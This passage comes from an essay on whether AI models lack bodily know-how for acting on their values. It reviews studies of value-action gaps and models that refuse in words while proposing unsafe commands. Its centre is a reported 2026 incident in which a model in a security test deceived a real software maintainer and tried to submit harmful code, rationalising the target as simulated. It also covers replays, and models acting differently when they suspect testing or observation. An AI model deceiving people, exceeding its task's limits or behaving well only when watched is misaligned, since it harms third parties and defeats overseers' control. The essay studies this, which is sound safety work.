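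Heylighen does not think language models have values in the way people do. Living things have to maintain themselves, and evolution has given them mechanisms that steer them away from harm, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Language models have only "acquired preferences", which lack the persistence that these bodily mechanisms give to human values. Heylighen thinks a robot body would not supply that persistence either, because metal and plastic do not have to maintain themselves from moment to moment.

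A defender of the argument could use this to revise step 5 to say that models understand well enough what people want, but nothing keeps their values stable, so a few thousand bad examples can change them. This fits emergent misalignment better than the original step does, but it is a claim about the stability of values, and the evidence from people is mixed. People have learned cruelty from armies, employers and governments despite having bodies that could feel pain, so a body is not enough to keep values stable. To find out whether a body helps, researchers would have to give the same bad examples to two otherwise similar systems, only one of which had to keep itself going, and see which changed more.

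## Models that state a rule and then break it

Bad training examples can change a model's values, but a model can also act against values it still states. Of all the recorded failures, these look most like knowledge-that without know-how. Ryle's soldier accepts all of Clausewitz's principles but commands badly. Similarly, the assistant might write that the mother's privacy matters and then order a camera for her bedroom. Step 5 of the argument attributes such failures to a lack of bodily know-how, but people with ordinary bodies also fall short of the values they profess, so this mismatch is not enough to support step 5.

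### What models say they value and what they choose

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models state with the actions they favour, using 14,800 actions from 12 cultures and 11 social topics. It found substantial mismatches, which varied a good deal between models and situations.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison and included people. They started with a standard questionnaire of 40 short statements, which measures how much someone cares about ten values, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. They then collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had language models write actions that would serve each value. Each question offered four options, and the researchers counted which values the choices served. In one request, a parent complains that a former partner is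 taking their three-year-old to play at a new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting about the agreement, and focusing on how much fun the boy will have.

Ten models from 2025 or earlier and 55 people answered both parts, and 47 of the people paid enough attention for their answers to count. The correlation between the values stated in the questionnaire and the values served by the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each profile has only ten values, so a difference this small means very little. A correlation of 0.32 across ten points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

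The models also agreed with each other more than people did. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while the correlation between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with the people's average choices. A model's advice is therefore close to what the average person would give, which may be a poor guide to what one particular mother wants.

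A weak match between the questionnaire answers and the Reddit answers doesn't necessarily show a failure to live up to one's values, because the questionnaire covers what matters to someone in general, while the Reddit questions are about how to handle somebody else's problem. For example, someone who loves adventure can sensibly tell a stranger with debts to keep a dull job.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best reflected it. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between recognising a value and acting on it, but the gap is small. The drop reached 10% when the researchers counted only questions a model had first answered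 correctly, but accuracy on those questions started at 100%, so it could not have risen.

People can show a much larger gap when they have something else to do. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a Princeton seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Half of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. The students had all been ill before, so a lack of bodily experience cannot explain why the late ones walked on.

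### Refusing in words

A model that operates software can break a rule more directly, because it produces commands as well as sentences. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, found that several leading models generated a proper refusal and still proposed the unsafe action. In the flat, the assistant would tell the daughter that it won't put a camera in her mother's bedroom while submitting an order for one. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the assistant had behaved well.

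Yu and colleagues also found that blocking the commands did not necessarily stop the models from proposing them. A record without violations may therefore reflect the block rather than the model's restraint. Training may have rewarded the words of a refusal more consistently than it rewarded not taking the action. If so, the model has learned to write refusals without reliably acting on them, and developers could correct this by scoring the commands as well as the written replies.

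Models sometimes state a rule and break it later. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to join in it during a simulated business exercise. An accountant could make the same mistake despite having a body, so a lack of bodily experience may not explain the model's failure.

### The incident of July 2026

The most closely studied case involves Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters in such tests to find out what the models are capable of.

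When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project unrelated to the test and deceived the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

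The model broke a rule that it had stated itself. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an article in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, quotes the model's written reasoning. Early on, the model rejected one approach because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

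### Telling the model that its target was real

The institute and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October 2026. The institute's was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When the record of a model's work on a long task grows too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from that. The institute's researchers took the summary from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, and added as many as 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

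When asked with about four additions in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic also replayed the incident, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn it that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

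| Stage | What the researchers added | Runs with an attack | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | Nothing | 83% | Infobae |
| Before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | 13% | Infobae |
| About to submit the code | 16 pieces of information about the target and the internet | 100% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| About to submit the code | The same information and an instruction not to attack | 12% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
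| Attack under way | Nothing | 98% | Infobae |
| Attack under way | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | 95% | Infobae |

The two investigations mostly tested at different times whether it helps to tell the model that real people could get hurt, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The institute added this information after Mythos 5 had settled on a plan and prepared the code. Anthropic's warning worked when given before the model had begun, but the evidence it supplied later had almost no effect, which agrees with the institute's result. Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as sound, and it then discounted evidence against it.

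At the late stage where 16 pieces of information had no effect, a direct instruction not to attack stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate of attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.) The model could therefore still stop, even though it had not responded to facts that should have made the instruction unnecessary.

This is probably the best evidence in the incident for a defender of step 5, because someone who grasped what it is like to be a victim would not need an order. But Anthropic's early warning, which only mentioned possible harm and gave no order, prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks. An assistant that behaved this way would probably leave the bookcase alone if it learned in advance that the mother held on to it, but if it learned this after booking a van to remove the bookcase, it might decide that the message must refer to some other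 piece of furniture.

### Four explanations of the attack

At least four explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no bodily grasp of harm | Describing the harm in words makes little difference at any stage |
| Reinforcement learning has strengthened the pursuit of tasks | The model breaks rules to finish its task, and obstacles stop it more often than scruples do |
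| The model reasons in a biased way about what is real | Its errors favour carrying on, and it judges the same evidence better when no task depends on it |
| The model fails to raise a consideration it has | It seldom mentions harm unprompted, and a reminder changes what it does |

The effect of Anthropic's early warning counts against the bodily explanation. Mythos 5 had no body in any of the replays, but the written warning made it attack far less often. Recognizing the harm also did not require much bodily understanding, since someone who has never been injured can understand that it is wrong to trick a stranger into accepting harmful code.

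A defender could argue more subtly that the model knows about harm but has no feeling to hold it back, much as EVR could list sensible options but not settle on one. On this view, people behave better because the thought of hurting someone makes them feel bad. But that feeling does not always stop them. In Stanley Milgram's first published study of obedience, from 1963, 26 of 40 men kept giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, though many of them sweated, trembled and groaned. The shocks increased in small steps, so before each new step a man had already done something nearly as bad. This is a little like the momentum that Anthropic describes.

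The model's misconduct served its task, which fits the second explanation, task pursuit. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models entered real systems during tests, found that the models pursued only the exercise they had been given. Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models held back in 100 further simulated scenarios. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account, whereas several other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

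Evidence that reinforcement learning caused this is weaker. The suspicion is reasonable, since this training often rewards a model for finishing a task and may not penalise how it did so. But the institute's researchers had little information about how the models were trained, and they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which has that information, found no single cause. Its records of reinforcement learning contained examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on. When it added more exercises designed to teach good conduct, biased reasoning became rarer in a separate test. Reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the problem or make it worse, depending on what developers reward.

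The institute's investigation provides good evidence of biased reasoning about what is real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them.

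Anthropic tested this in one of the earlier incidents by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They had the same network as the model in the incident and also had no body, so the difference must have come from the task and the work already done on it. People also explain away evidence, as when a buyer who loves a house finds reasons to dismiss the damp.

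But biased reasoning does not explain every attack. In another of the earlier incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted it to attack anyway. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real. In those cases, correcting the mistake about reality might have made no difference.

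The last explanation is that the model did not think of the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning in runs where models attacked, and found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of them, depending on the model. This resembles the word studies, in which models rated emotions and sensations well when asked but seldom listed them unprompted. It also explains why a warning at the start was so effective, and why models gave better answers than their conduct would suggest, since a question about harm brings up the subject. It does not explain why Mythos 5 continued when its notes repeatedly told it that the target was a real person. (A model may also take something into account without writing it down, so the true figures could be higher.)

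The last three explanations are compatible and may apply at different stages. A model focused on its task might begin without considering the people it could hurt, then interpret any evidence about them in a way that lets it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar for the later stage, which they call "motivated reasoning". They think the motive is probably to complete the task, though they accept that this is hard to establish.

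A model's answers are also an imperfect measure of what it knows. In the institute's replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would cause real harm. But when asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. In the earlier incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

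### Why newer models attacked less

Both organisations found that newer models behaved better. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate for later Anthropic models was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models did so at the same point in 0% to 13%.

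None of the newer models had a body. If their training taught them to respect limits, developers can correct this sort of failure without giving the models bodies. But the newer models also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not claim that the newer models' values have improved, and a defender of step 5 can say that the underlying fault may remain.

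The older models' low rates are hard to interpret for a different reason. Opus 4.8 delivered harmful code in 8% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, but when they held back they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might have attacked more if they had been more capable. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each version, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's rate could also exaggerate the danger. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were made up. A model that recognises a simulation may do things in it that it would not do to real people. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it recreated one of the earlier incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

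For these reasons, replays of one model are better evidence about causes than comparisons between models. Researchers changed the notes and kept the model the same, and Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its conduct was being tested. But the replays all concerned computer security. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic thinks the underlying failures may not be specific to such tasks, but neither investigation compared different kinds of harm. The bodily explanation would gain support if a model in the middle of a task ignored warnings about a fall or a burn more often than equally important warnings about a lost document.

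### Millière on shallow alignment

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who also worked on the theory of grounding with Coelho Mollo, had proposed a more general explanation for such failures in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025). He was mainly concerned with people who trick models into giving harmful help. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to follow several norms, chiefly to be helpful, honest and harmless.
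2. In some situations these norms conflict, for instance when helping one person would harm another.
3. Training on people's preferences strengthens a model's dispositions to respond in approved ways. It does not give the model a reliable ability to notice a conflict between norms and reason its way to a resolution.
4. A user can therefore present a harmful request so that it triggers the disposition to help and not the disposition to refuse.
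5. Such alignment is shallow, because it depends on which disposition the situation happens to trigger.

People can also be manipulated, but Millière draws on moral psychology to argue that deliberation gives them some protection. Someone who feels pressed to do a favour can stop and ask whether it would be wrong. Millière thought the reasoning models of the time had not solved the problem, even though they wrote out their thoughts before answering.

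In the July incident, the conflict arose because Mythos 5 could not find an acceptable way to finish its task, not because anyone was trying to trick it. The model responded differently to a direct question about harm than to an unfinished task, which is roughly what we would expect from Millière's account. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

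However, the incident also shows that more deliberation does not always solve the problem. Mythos 5 wrote a great deal about whether its target was real, and much of this reasoning helped it to continue. In one of the institute's replays, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk of harming real people. It investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated and went ahead. A model has to be able to reach a conclusion that would stop its work, and Millière's third premise, that current training does not reliably teach this, may be correct. Emergent misalignment also fits his description of alignment as shallow, since a small amount of bad training data changed how a model behaved.

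If Millière is right, these models can state norms but lack the know-how to apply them reliably when the norms conflict with each other or with a task. Millière attributes this to how developers train models to handle conflicts, rather than to the absence of a body. A newspaper editor who drops a good story because it would expose a source has this know-how, and probably learned it from arguments with colleagues and from earlier mistakes. Developers can give a model similar practice in software by rewarding it for leaving a task unfinished when it could finish only by hurting somebody.
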